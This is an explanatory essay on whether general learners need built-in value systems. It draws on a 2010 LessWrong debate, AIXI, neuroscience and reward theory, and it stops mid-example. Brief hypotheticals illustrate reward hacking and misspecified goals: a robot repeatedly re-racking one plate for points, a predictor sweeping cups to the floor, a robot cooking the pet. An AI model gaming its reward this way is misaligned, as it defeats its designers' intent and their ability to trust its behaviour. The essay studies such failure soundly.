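# Does a general learning algorithm need an explicit value system, or only a learning substrate and some innate drives?

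## What is being asked?

A general learning algorithm is a procedure that can learn many kinds of skill and knowledge from experience, without a separate program for each. The human brain seems to contain at least one. Researchers have long hoped to write another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of tasks a person can. They disagree about what else a system with such an algorithm needs in order to have any motivation. Some think a few simple built-in drives are enough, perhaps only a drive to survive, and that experience supplies the rest. Others think that whatever turns experience into motivation is already a value system, and that its details determine what the learner ends up wanting.

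Both views appear in a 2010 argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. *Dreams of AIXI* (jacob_cannell, 2010) argued that powerful intelligences will run so many simulated universes that people probably live in one. In the comments, a long exchange between Jacob Cannell and a commenter shown as James moved from simulations to the question of where an AI's values would come from.

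Cannell doubted that anyone could hard-code the goals of a human-level AI. He expected a newly built one to be mostly blank, like an infant's brain, and to learn its ethics from parents and culture, as he thought children do. James asked on what basis it would learn. He argued that even an AI that starts with no values has some process for acquiring them, and an arbitrary process might not lead to human values. Cannell granted that designers must hard-code something, since brains have circuits for hunger and for avoiding pain. But he thought that in humans the learned beliefs of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, increasingly override those circuits.

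He then went further, writing "I'm not convinced that an AGI needs a value system in the first place," apart from the basic value of surviving. In his account, most of an infant's learning is unsupervised learning in the cortex and has little or nothing to do with a value system. Most of the infant's drives seemed optional to him. He thought the bare essentials might be the cortical learning system and perhaps imprinting, the fast early learning that fixes an attachment to a particular individual or model. James replied that "for any learning of values to happen, you must have a mechanism", and that the mechanism's complexity shows how specific it is.

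The two disagreed less than it seemed. Neither believed that the genome contains adult morality. Cannell had also qualified his remark by saying that he took "value system" to mean something like a morality, a mechanism for evaluating goals. When James asked whether he really meant to build an AI that could not evaluate goals, Cannell said he did not. He wrote that evaluating goals is only rating possible futures, and that survival could be the single value used to rate them. So the disagreement is partly about what "value system" means. The rest is about whether what designers must build in is small and generic, or specific enough that a slightly different version would produce a different creature.

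The answer affects how an AGI should be designed. If Cannell is right, designers can build a good learner, add a few drives and leave the rest to its upbringing. But if James is right, they must first specify its motivation carefully, because upbringing works only through what they have specified.

### A robot in a kitchen

Suppose an engineer puts a robot with a camera, wheels and an arm in a kitchen. The robot has a learning algorithm, a fixed rule that changes the robot's stored numbers in response to input from its sensors. The algorithm and the layout of the network it runs on make up the robot's learning substrate, the general machinery for learning that it has before it has learned anything. At first, the robot has no information about cups.

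Suppose the algorithm starts by only predicting. At each moment it uses the current camera image and motor command to predict the next image. When that image arrives a fraction of a second later, the algorithm measures the error and adjusts its stored numbers so that it would predict slightly better in the same situation. When the arm first nudges a cup over the edge of the counter, the robot may well predict that the cup will hang in the air. After a few hundred cups, it predicts the fall, and perhaps the pieces. Nobody has to label the images or grade the predictions, because the next image provides the correct answer. Researchers now call this self-supervised learning; Cannell called it "unsupervised" in 2010. It builds a world model, which is stored knowledge the robot can use to work out what would happen if it pushed, grasped or waited.

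The world model predicts the outcomes of actions but does not rank them. It predicts that one motor command will leave a whole cup on the counter and that another will leave a broken cup on the floor. Even a perfect model would only predict both outcomes accurately.

Reinforcement learning adds a ranking. The robot now receives a number after each step, the reward, and the algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. The engineer might write one that gives plus 1 for each clean plate in the rack, minus 5 for each breakage, and plus 10 for reaching the charger on a low battery. This code may be stored inside the robot, but as James pointed out in the thread, to the learning algorithm it is part of the environment and has to be learned about like the rest. In an animal, the parts of the reward function are innate drives,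 built-in processes such as hunger and pain that make some states rewarding or aversive without prior learning. The robot's reward for reaching the charger is a crude form of hunger.

A value function is something else, though the names invite confusion. The reward function scores what is happening now. The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come. One common way of learning it applies this rule after every step:

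new V(s) = old V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − old V(s)]

Here s is the situation the robot leaves, s′ is the one it enters, and r is the reward it receives on the way. α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ, a little below 1, makes distant reward count for less. In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and every value starts at zero. The robot rolls from the doorway onto the charger, receives 10, and the run ends. The value of the doorway rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. On the next run, the robot rolls from the sink to the doorway and receives no reward, but the value of the sink still rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

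The spot by the sink now has value for the robot, although the robot has never received a reward there. With more experience, value can spread to the hallway, a clear path across the floor, and the click of the charger's lid. This is much of what people mean when they say that a learner acquires its values from experience. In this robot, though, all of these values derive from the reward of 10 that an engineer typed in.

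### The ideal case: AIXI

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents AIXI, a mathematical model of a super-intelligent agent that he developed in a series of papers and a 2005 book. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward and outputs an action. To predict, it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one, and it drops programs that predict wrongly. This method of prediction is known as Solomonoff induction. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs. Yudkowsky and Muhia, in the LessWrong wiki entry *AIXI*, compare it to a perfect rolling sphere, an unrealistic case that one must be able to picture before taking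 on harder ones. No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever halts. Cannell, in *Dreams of AIXI*, describes a computable, time-limited version as still optimal. That version is optimal only relative to the programs it has time to test, and the testing would take far too long on any real machine.

AIXI matters to the argument about values because it separates prediction from reward. It is an optimal agent for maximising "an environmental reward signal", in the words of *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety*, and its definition doesn't fix what the signal rewards. A copy rewarded for clean plates and a copy rewarded for smashed ones would use the same method of prediction with equal skill. Practical versions keep this separation and still need a reward signal. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness and colleagues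 (2010) built the first computationally feasible approximation, which is also a reinforcement learner. They replaced the full set of programs with an extended form of context tree weighting, a prediction method that blends many simple models of recent history, and replaced the exhaustive search through possible futures with random sampling. They reported encouraging results in several test domains that were unknown to the agent, partly hidden from it and subject to chance.

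AIXI is therefore weak evidence for either side. One can define a supremely capable learner without specifying its motivation, which fits Cannell's picture of a general engine. But somebody has to specify that motivation before the learner does anything in particular, which is close to what James argued. And because AIXI assumes unlimited computation, it doesn't show how many drives a creature with limited computation might need in order to learn well.

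### Three questions in one argument

Much of the confusion in the thread arises because the two men answered three questions as if they were one. The kitchen robot example helps distinguish them.

One question is what a learner needs in order to find out about the world. The robot got its world model from prediction alone, with no reward. Cannell's remark about infants bears on this question, as does his claim that two universal intelligences with different rewards would, given enough time and observations, converge on the same beliefs about their environment. James accepted this for physics but called it irrelevant to morality. He could also have questioned the claim's assumption that both learners see enough. A robot rewarded only for plates may never open the cellar door, and its model of the cellar will stay poor. Theorists have proved that even AIXI does not, in general, explore enough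 to guarantee the best behaviour in the long run. So even when the learning rule doesn't use reward, reward can affect what a learner knows by influencing where it goes and looks.

To act, the robot also needs a way to choose among the options its world model forecasts, such as pushing the cup, grasping it or leaving it alone. Reward and a value function can provide this. So can a reflex that turns the wheels toward the charger whenever the battery runs low, with no forecasting at all. The engineer could also have the robot do whatever its model predicts the owner would do in its place. It would then wash plates without a reward function of its own, and its behavior would reflect the owner's preferences as long as the predictions were accurate. Cannell's survival objective, in which the agent's only goal is to continue existing, is a proposal for how to choose actions. It gives the agent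 one standard for rating its options, which may be all that action strictly requires, even if the resulting agent is undesirable.

Even if both needs are met, it is still open which values the learner will come to have. Suppose two robots have the same algorithm, kitchen and owner, but one has a reward function that counts clean plates and the other has one that counts approving tones of voice. Both will learn the same things about how cups fall. But after a year, the first robot washes dishes in the middle of the night, while the second leaves them until someone is there to approve. If the owner tries to stop the noise at night by scolding, the second robot would learn to avoid being scolded, because it soon finds that scolding and approval do not go together. Scolding would affect the first robot's behaviour only if it predicted something about plates.

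James gave a more everyday example, in which a baby cries when you pinch it but not when you bend a paperclip. He argued that moral teaching starts from such reactions, and that a learner without them will not take in the lesson as a child does. Cannell answered that the drives nudge a child toward company and smiles and away from pain, but are far too simple to contain an idea such as the wrongness of slavery, which some cultures have taught and others have not. These claims are compatible, since in the kitchen example the owner supplied the content of the lesson and the reward function determined whether anything was learned from it.

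Cannell and James disagreed mainly about how closely an AI's innate drives must match human ones for it to learn human morality. Cannell expected that designers could drop many human drives, including sexuality, keep a drive to learn and some form of imprinting, and still raise an AI on human morality. He thought the AI could acquire an alien morality only by inventing one from scratch or learning it from aliens. James expected that only a tiny, oddly shaped subset of possible drives would respond to human teaching in a human way. He thought an engineer who picked a simple set by hand would probably miss that subset, and the AI would then learn an alien morality from ordinary human parents.

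## What counts as a value system?

James used the term "value system" very broadly. He argued that if you trace the causes of any action back far enough, you find some mechanism that turned inputs into motivation, even if it is only a pattern in a clump of artificial neurons. Every agent has a value system in this sense, so there is no sensible reason to doubt that an AGI needs one. Cannell doubted that an AGI needs a value system because he had something more like a morality in mind. Researchers in planning, neuroscience, robotics and economics use the phrase, or a similar one, for several other things, so a claim that is true of one kind of value system can easily be false of another.

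### Five meanings

In everyday speech, a value system is a set of moral beliefs, for example that slavery is wrong or that adults should look after their aging parents. People can state, teach and argue over these beliefs. Sarma and Hay (2016) use the phrase this way in *Mammalian Value Systems* when they ask whether one AI could respect the desires of cultures whose value systems conflict.

To someone who builds planning software, "value system" suggests a function that scores possible futures. George Edgin Pugh, writing in *Zygon* about a decade of work on automated planning, reported that as planning problems became more complex, practical designs converged on what he called a "value-driven decision system", and the alternatives became less and less feasible. He thought similar problems had probably arisen in the evolution of brains. A traditional chess engine is a simple example: it searches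 several moves ahead, scores each position it could reach (perhaps 9 points for a queen and 1 for a pawn), and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Cannell used this meaning when he said that evaluating goals is only rating possible futures.

Sarma and Hay also use "value system" in a more basic sense, to mean the goal structure that guides an agent's actions, as distinct from its cognitive abilities. In their example, a household robot with badly specified goals correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. In reinforcement learning this goal structure is the reward function, and in an animal it is a set of innate drives. Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. Attachment, anger and playfulness come from the mammalian part. They think much of what people call values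 derives from the combination of the three and need not be in an AI's initial goals.

Economists and decision theorists usually care less about the agent's internals. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's choices between gambles. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, its preferences must not be circular, a small enough change in probabilities must not reverse a preference, and mixing the same third gamble equally into two others must not change which one it prefers. They proved that an agent meeting these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the average of a number called utility. An observer can work out the utilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the kitchen robot prefers a clean plate to an empty rack, and an empty rack to a broken plate, and we assign the clean plate a utility of 1 and the broken plate 0. If the robot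 is indifferent between a certain empty rack and a gamble with a 70% chance of a clean plate and a 30% chance of a broken one, the empty rack has a utility of 0.7.

The theorem doesn't require the robot to store these numbers, so researchers can now look for such preferences in language models too. But this definition of a value system can become too easy to satisfy. A robot that swaps a cup for a bowl, the bowl for a plate and the plate for the original cup seems to have circular preferences. An observer can still describe them as consistent by treating "a cup after a plate" as a different outcome from "a cup at the start". Consistency is informative only if the observer decides beforehand what counts as the same outcome.

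In neuroscience and robotics, a value system is usually a signal that marks certain events as worth learning from. This is the least familiar meaning and the most relevant to Cannell's claims about infants.

### A signal that something is worth learning

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman held that development gives each brain a large and varied set of circuits, and that experience then strengthens some and weakens others. This selection needs a criterion. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, calls the built-in criteria "values" and shows how they work in Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. Nobody programmed it to follow objects with its eye, but one of its values was "seeing is better than not seeing".

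At first the eye moves more or less at random. Eventually a movement brings an object to the center of the retina, and a detector there responds to the strong stimulation. The detector needs no learning, and it contains no information about how to move the eye.

A value system's response spreads as a modulatory signal that changes how readily connections elsewhere can learn. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) explain why certain systems in real brains suit this job. These systems respond to cues that mattered in evolution, their fibers reach many areas of the brain, and they release substances that can alter changes in connection strength. In an interview for Web of Stories, Edelman described them as "diffuse ascending systems that you are born with" and gave dopamine and acetylcholine as examples of the chemicals involved.

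When the signal arrives, it strengthens the connections that were active shortly before, since those may have produced the successful movement. Edelman states this rule in words. A simple version in symbols is:

change in w = η × v × e

Here w is the strength of a connection, η is the learning rate, v is the value signal, and e is a fading trace of the connection's recent activity. With η = 0.1 and v = 1, a connection with a trace of 0.8 gains 0.08, and an inactive one gains nothing. If v is 0, no connection changes, however active it was. Some irrelevant connections will gain strength by chance, but the ones that help to center objects gain it repeatedly.

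After enough experience, Darwin III tracked objects, reached for them, and sorted 55 of them into two classes. No two copies behaved identically, but they tended to converge on behavior that their values favored. When Edelman's group removed the value networks, no convergent behavior appeared. They found the same with Darwin IV, which controlled a real wheeled robot about a meter high that collected and sorted blocks. These results show that the machines needed their value circuits to develop convergent behavior. They are weaker evidence about learners in general, because the designers had given the machines no other way to distinguish useful movements from useless ones.

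Learning can also change what triggers the value signal. Friston and colleagues let the connections leading into the value system change by the same process, so that an initially neutral cue could come to trigger it. Their simulated creature learned to discriminate between sounds without any direct positive reinforcement, and even with slight negative reinforcement. *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior* describes a robot, Darwin V, whose modifiable value system at first responded only to the "taste" of objects. The spot by the sink acquired value for the kitchen robot in the same way, because it led to the charger.

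Reinforcement learning also offers a more exact account of what the brain broadcasts. Schultz (1997) reviews how temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes the kitchen robot's update rule, can explain the activity of dopamine neurons. On this account, the dopamine signal resembles the error in brackets in that rule, which is the difference between what the learner expected and what it got. If a light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the dopamine response shifts from the food to the light. The mouse still eats the food and finds it rewarding, but now expects it. So even in one animal, the reward function, which determines what is good, can differ from the learning signal, which determines when to update.

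Roboticists who build machines that develop through experience, as children do, adopted the term and use it more loosely. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, defines a robot's value system as a subsystem that "mediates the saliency of environmental stimuli". She sorts existing designs into biological (such as models of hunger-like drives), cognitive (such as curiosity) and a few social ones. Her experiments with a Lego robot compared novelty-seeking, interest, competence-seeking and random exploration. In the novelty version, every kind of observation starts out highly novel, becomes less novel as the robot encounters it again, and regains novelty while it is absent. The learning algorithm uses the current novelty as its reward, so here the learning signal and the reward function are the same number. In Huang and Weng's *Novelty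 and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, the value system also evaluates candidate actions, so the term includes the planner's meaning as well.

Some roboticists do not accept that value belongs in a separate module. In *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo used simulated evolution to design a two-wheeled agent that approached lights and continuously estimated how well it was doing. In one typical agent, the estimate was high when only the left sensor detected the light, middling when both did, and near zero otherwise. The estimate worked because of how the agent moved, and would make no sense in isolation. The agent turned right until its left sensor detected the light, approached with the light on its left, and then circled it counterclockwise.

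The researchers then froze the estimator and used its output alone to select which changes to the agent's sensor-to-motor connections to keep. The agent quickly got worse at seeking light, and after 50 generations it was avoiding the light, having found other ways to keep it on its left. The experiment shows that a signal can be accurate for one set of habits but reward the wrong behavior once learning changes those habits. It doesn't show that the brain's value signals are this fragile, because the estimator had not evolved to guide learning.

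### LeCun's cost module

In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture with an explicit place for values. Most of its modules handle perception, memory, prediction and action. A separate cost module gives each actual or imagined state a number that the agent tries to keep low.

The module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and stays fixed during learning. It measures something like discomfort, so designers could include terms for damage, low energy or anything else they want the agent to avoid. The critic estimates future intrinsic cost. To train it, the system recalls an earlier state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that followed, and adjusts the critic so that its estimate for the earlier state is closer to that cost.

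To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, its world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. The agent then changes the sequence to lower the total cost. A robot near the edge of a staircase has no damage to detect yet, but its critic can assign a high cost to that position because earlier falls began in similar places.

LeCun's design therefore has a reward function (the intrinsic cost with its sign reversed), a value function (the critic), and a procedure that uses both to score possible futures. Its world model learns mainly by self-supervised prediction, so it doesn't need Edelman's kind of signal. Cannell could cite how much of the system is general learning machinery, and James could cite the intrinsic cost, which LeCun insisted on fixing in advance because a cost that could learn might drift toward bad behavior. The paper was a proposal and left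 open which terms the intrinsic cost should contain.

### Five cases

Even a simple machine can have a value system under some of the five meanings but not others. The chess engine here is a traditional one with a hand-written scoring rule, and the prediction network learns only from recorded data.

| | Moral code | Scores possible futures | Reward function or innate drives | Learning signal | Consistent preferences |
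|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, it only compares the present temperature with a setting | Only by analogy | No, it never learns | Yes, trivially |
| Chess engine | No | Yes | No, its scoring rule is fixed and it receives no reward | No | Yes, within chess |
| AIXI | None built in | Yes, by expected total reward | Yes, but its definition leaves open what earns reward | No, it learns from every observation | Yes |
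| Newborn | No | Unclear | Yes, including hunger and pain | Yes | Partly, though it makes few choices to test |
| Network trained only to predict | No, though it may model other people's | No, it estimates how likely they are | Disputed, since it has a training loss | No separate one | Not as a bare predictor |

AIXI does not need a signal that marks important events, because it has unlimited computation and can use everything it observes. A newborn has a limited brain and little time to learn, so marking some events as important could help it a great deal. This is a reason to have a value system, separate from any role in morality or in choosing between goals.

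### Is a training loss a value?

The prediction network is the hard case. Its loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Suppose a cup pushed to a certain point falls 90% of the time. If the network gives a probability q that it will fall, a common choice of loss has this average value:

average loss = −0.9 × ln(q) − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 if the network outputs 50%, 0.47 if it outputs 99%, and 0.33, the lowest possible value, if it outputs 90%. Training therefore pushes the network's output toward the true probability.

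One answer is that the loss is clearly a value, because it scores some outputs better than others and it shaped everything the network does, much as hunger and pain shape an animal. James's broad definition would surely include it. Someone who looked only at behavior could add that the trained network acts as if it prefers accurate predictions.

One argument for the opposite answer is that the training program computes the loss outside the network, which keeps predicting after engineers switch that program off. Another is that the loss ranks predictions, while a value system in most of the senses above ranks outcomes. Correctly predicting a smashed cup scores as well as correctly predicting a whole one. If the network valued low loss as a goal and had an arm, it might sweep every cup onto the floor so that it could no longer be wrong about whether they would fall. Training on recordings doesn't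 push it toward such behavior, because its predictions can't change what the camera recorded.

Even a genuine reward can differ from what the learner comes to want. The online essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that human values are the estimates of a learned critic in the brain. A commenter objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, yet he doesn't want it. He argued that separating his reward circuitry from the rest of his brain would lose information needed to learn his values. The essay's author replied that the critic also learns to rate withdrawal and degradation very badly, which helps explain why he doesn't want heroin. They still disagreed about how much of a person's values the critic holds, but both were describing values that a person learns over a lifetime, in addition to the original reward.

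If a network only predicts recorded data, its loss is better described as a standard that engineers apply to it than as one of its own values. But if its outputs affect what it sees next, and training reinforces outputs that make later predictions easier, the loss works as a reward for actions. The network could then develop a preference for a predictable world.

### What Cannell and James still disagreed about

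Defining "value system" resolves much of the disagreement. Neither man thought a learner had to start with a moral code, and Cannell's survival objective is already a way to score possible futures. If a value system is a pattern of consistent preferences, whether to build one in is the wrong question, because the pattern describes what an agent does and isn't a part that an engineer installs.

Researchers still disagree about how detailed the innate drives must be, and roboticists have met the same problem. Rohde and Di Paolo cite a textbook on intelligent robots in which Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier describe a trade-off between very specific value systems, which make behavior inflexible, and very general ones, which constrain it too little. The light-seeking agent partly supports James's worry about hand-picked drives, because it suggests that a drive that works in a human body might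 reward something quite different in a machine that moves and senses in another way.

Whether an infant's cortex learns mostly without a value system, as Cannell claims, is also still an open factual question. In Edelman's theory, even sorting the world into kinds of object depends on value, because value signals help determine which connections grow stronger. Self-supervised networks can learn a great deal about objects without any such signal, but that doesn't show whether an infant's cortex learns the same way.

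## Must something be built in before values can be learned?

Even if an infant's cortex learns about objects with no value signal, something has to connect what it learns to what the infant tries to get. James argued that no learner can acquire this connection entirely from experience. Nothing an AI sees or hears will change its preferences, he wrote, unless something in the AI already reacts to that input in that way. Written out in full, the argument is a regress:

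1. An input changes what an agent wants, or how it will respond to later inputs, only if something in the agent already responds to that input by making the change.
2. If the agent learned to respond in this way, some earlier input changed it so that it would.
3. By premise 1, that earlier input had this effect only because something in the agent already responded to it.
4. Every agent has a beginning, so the chain of earlier responses cannot go back forever.
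5. Therefore the response at the start of the chain was not learned.

A kitchen robot that earns reward from approving tones of voice learns to avoid scolding because its update rule lowers the value of any situation that turns out worse than expected. An engineer wrote that rule and the reward function before the robot had experienced anything, so the robot did not learn either of them.

### Hume and the tortoise

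A precursor of the argument appears in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), which holds that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A thirsty man can work out by reasoning that the well is to his left, but he walks there because he is thirsty. A being with perfect reason and no passions would know where the well was but have no motive to go there.

Lewis Carroll found a similar difficulty in logic, in a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky retells it in *Created Already In Motion* (2008) and extends it to values. The tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But it declines to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. So Achilles asks it to accept a third statement, that if the first two are true, the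 conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can keep adding statements of this kind forever without getting the tortoise to draw it.

The tortoise lacks what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, a process that actually adds Y to its beliefs whenever they include both X and "if X then Y". No further belief can substitute for that process. He makes the same point about motivation using an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind that believes pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks, can conclude that pulling this toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing. To act, it also needs a process that sends whatever it labels fuzzle to its action system. Believing that it would be fuzzle to have such a process doesn't help, unless the mind already replaces its own code with code it considers more fuzzle. Yudkowsky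 concludes that no argument is good enough to work on a rock, and that "a mind must be created already in motion".

A commenter on the post objected that the regress starts again, because the tortoise could demand a second dynamic that tells it to run the first. The reply was that a dynamic is a process rather than a statement. A cup falls off a counter without an instruction to obey gravity, and a program runs without a belief that it should.

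### How much the regress proves

The regress argument seems sound for learning, though premise 1 has exceptions outside learning. A power surge that corrupts the robot's memory might change what the robot seeks, even though the robot has no mechanism for responding to power surges. Someone could also take a rock apart and build a computer from the material. Neither case involves an agent learning a value.

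The argument establishes that an unlearned mechanism exists, but that mechanism may be tiny. In the robot that does whatever its model predicts its owner would do, a single line of code turns knowledge into action by sending the predicted action to the motors. With that line, the robot could come to wash dishes, observe quiet hours and take special care of the good china, none of which the line mentions. Cannell had this sort of thing in mind when he agreed that designers must hard-code something but added that this rules out very little.

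The mechanism also doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a value. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that in people, some things already go to the action system before anyone has an idea of which things are "fuzzle", and that the label comes later. A newborn turns toward a nipple without any standard for rating its options.

Carroll's story of the tortoise is about beliefs. No observation changes a belief unless some unlearned process updates beliefs, yet nobody infers that knowledge of chemistry is innate. The same form of argument therefore can't show that kindness is innate. James claimed that the details of the starting mechanism matter, not that kindness is innate, and beliefs and values do seem to differ in this respect. If two robots start with different guesses about cups, seeing cups fall will correct them both. But the reward of plus 1 for a clean plate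 isn't a guess, so no observation can show it to be wrong.

### One drive set among 2^1024

James tried to quantify how specific the starting mechanism has to be. The description length of a set of drives is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it. He supposed that human drives would take about a kilobit (1,024 bits, enough to store 128 characters of plain text), which he thought was an extremely low estimate. There are 2^1024, or roughly 1.8 × 10^308, possible strings of this length, and James thought that most of them would give wildly alien minds.

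James applied the same reasoning to a list in which Cannell put the constant influence of people's social drives into words: live in groups, share information, smiles are good, protect babies, and so on. At one bit per character, James estimated the list at 214 bits, which still corresponds to about 2.6 × 10^64 possibilities.

These figures leave out the information needed to define the words. "Smiles are good" is short because an English reader already knows what a smile is, whereas a robot's code would have to specify which patterns of pixels count as one. Cannell made the same point about "Paperclips are good", which comes to 19 bits on James's count but which Cannell said designers would find a very complex drive to add. James welcomed the correction, because if the description of a paperclip counts toward the total, the description of a smile does too, and human drives need far more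 than a kilobit.

The count also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall a standard theorem that switching universal computers changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. That constant hardly matters for a description of a billion bits. But the translator could easily be longer than the description of a drive set of about a thousand bits, so "1,024 bits" means little unless the language is specified.

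Cannell replied that the space of possible drives is mostly empty, because almost all designs would fail to produce a working creature. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because even if only one string in 2^500 gave a working creature, 2^524 such strings would remain. James added that if a learner needs a very particular kind of motivation to be intelligent at all, that motivation is part of the design of its intelligence.

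Cannell's better reply was that designers will copy drives from the brain or build them on purpose, rather than pick them at random, just as chip designers start from earlier chips. This is correct, so the number of alternatives doesn't by itself give a probability of failure. A one-megabyte photograph is one of 2^8,000,000 possible files of that size, and people copy photographs every day without trouble. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise expects AI designers to aim for a small range of the possible goals, and thinks human goals are the easiest for them to understand and attempt. He also warns that they may install exactly the goals they intended and realise only later that they wanted something else.

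Human drives are harder to copy than photographs. A computer has the complete original of a photograph, and one wrong pixel hardly shows, but nobody has a complete list of human drives, and a small difference in a reward function can have large effects. Suppose an engineer means to give the kitchen robot a point for every clean plate in the rack at the end of the day, but writes code that gives a point each time the robot puts a clean plate in the rack. The two rules differ by a few words, but under the second the robot can keep earning points by repeatedly taking out one plate and putting it back. James thought that designers would not know by intuition which details are safe to change.

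Some small differences in innate drives are harmless, though. When James gave comfort from physical contact as an example of a drive that moral teaching relies on, Cannell answered that he had found physical contact repellent as a child and saw no connection between it and morality. James suggested that moral lessons have evolved to work despite most of the variation in people's drives, so a child who cares little about frowns may still learn through the wish to belong to a group. If he is right, moral teaching can tolerate differences about as large as those found among people. That would give some reassurance to a designer who copies human drives closely, but little to one who starts with a short list of drives.

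### Redrawing the agent

James also had an argument that didn't depend on counting. Suppose we draw a balloon around an AI, label it "agent", and shrink it until the AI's reward function lies outside. Then we copy the diagram and change only the reward function in the copy. The two balloons now contain identical learners that face different environments, because the reward function is part of what lies outside.

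This may sound like a trick, but the standard theory of reinforcement learning draws the boundary in the same place. In Leike and Hutter's version, the observation and the reward reach the agent together, as one percept:

percept at step t = (observation at step t, reward at step t)

The environment is whatever determines the probability of each percept, given the actions and percepts so far. Two environments that produce the same observations but different rewards are different environments. Suppose two robots each put a plate in the rack while the owner is asleep, and their cameras record the same scene. The robot rewarded for clean plates receives (plate in rack, 1), and the robot rewarded for approval receives (plate in rack, 0).

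According to the boundary argument, two AIs with the same learning algorithm, raised by the same parents in the same house, have different experiences from the start if their reward functions differ. When the parents teach a lesson, both AIs hear the same sounds but receive different rewards. This removes one reason for confidence in upbringing, because we can't assume that AIs raised the same way have had the same experience and should therefore turn out alike.

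We can't tell how far apart the two learners will end up by moving a line on a diagram. If their reward functions disagree only about a situation that never arises, they will have identical histories. A network that only predicts recorded data and receives no reward has no reward function to move outside the balloon. Cannell could accept the whole argument and still hope to build a learner in which the part outside the balloon was very small.

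### When learners come to agree

Cannell answered the boundary argument by claiming that general intelligences with different rewards eventually reach the same beliefs. He thought that a given environment has a single correct description, and that science is an example of how agents find it. In his account, versions of AIXI that "see" different rewards would settle on the same physics but have different motivations.

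A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 supports a good deal of this. Suppose two agents begin with different probabilities, P and Q, and then watch the same endless stream of data. After n observations, measure the largest disagreement between them about any future event A:

d(n) = largest value, over all events A, of |P(A given the first n observations) − Q(A given the first n observations)|

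Statisticians call this the total variation distance, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes its shrinking to zero as merging "in a strong sense". It covers events that depend on the whole future as well as the next observation. The theorem's main condition is absolute continuity, which means that Q must give probability zero to every event that P does. If this holds, d(n) goes to zero with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition also holds in the other direction, the same is true according to P. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, say in everyday terms that the agents must agree on what events are possible.

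QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents watching the same coin, which has a 65% chance of landing heads. At the start, a sceptic gives heads a probability of 11% on the next flip, and an optimist gives it 89%. After 600 flips, 64.3% of them heads, the sceptic's probability is about 63.5% and the optimist's about 64.7%. The total variation distance has dropped from 0.99 to 0.23. It falls more slowly than the gap on the next flip because the agents still disagree slightly about the coin's exact bias, which affects their probabilities for very long runs. The 1962 theorem strictly applies when the coin's bias is drawn at random from one of the agents' starting distributions. For a coin with a fixed bias, a different theorem gives the same convergence.

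Agreement fails if the agents rule out too much in advance. Suppose one is certain that the coin's bias is 60% and the other that it is 70%. No sequence of flips can change either agent's mind, and the distance stays at 1, because one is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 60% and the other is sure it won't. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

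*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on the Bayesian interpretation, the theorem means that one forecaster believes the two sets of forecasts will converge. For its forecasts to converge to the truth, a learner must also have assigned the real world some probability at the start. AIXI meets this condition in computable environments, because its prior, meaning its starting weights, rules out nothing that can happen in them. If two learners of this kind passively watch the same computable stream, their forecasts will converge whatever their reward functions are, and in that case Cannell is right.

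### Two robots and two rooms

Agents' actions affect what they observe, so two agents in the same environment may see different data. Suppose a house has a pantry and a library, with a lamp in each. Each day, the pantry lamp is lit with probability 90% and the library lamp with probability 20%. Two identical robots live there, and each visits one room a day. One receives a point whenever it visits the pantry, and the other whenever it visits the library. Each robot knows its own rule. The lamps don't affect the points.

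Each robot starts with no idea how often either lamp is lit, and estimates the chance as (times lit + 1) / (visits + 2), a standard formula for this situation. With no visits it gives 1/2. After 98 days the pantry robot has found the pantry lamp lit 88 times, and the library robot has found the library lamp lit 20 times. Their estimates are:

| | Pantry lamp | Library lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry robot | 0.89 | 0.50 |
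| Library robot | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| True chance | 0.90 | 0.20 |

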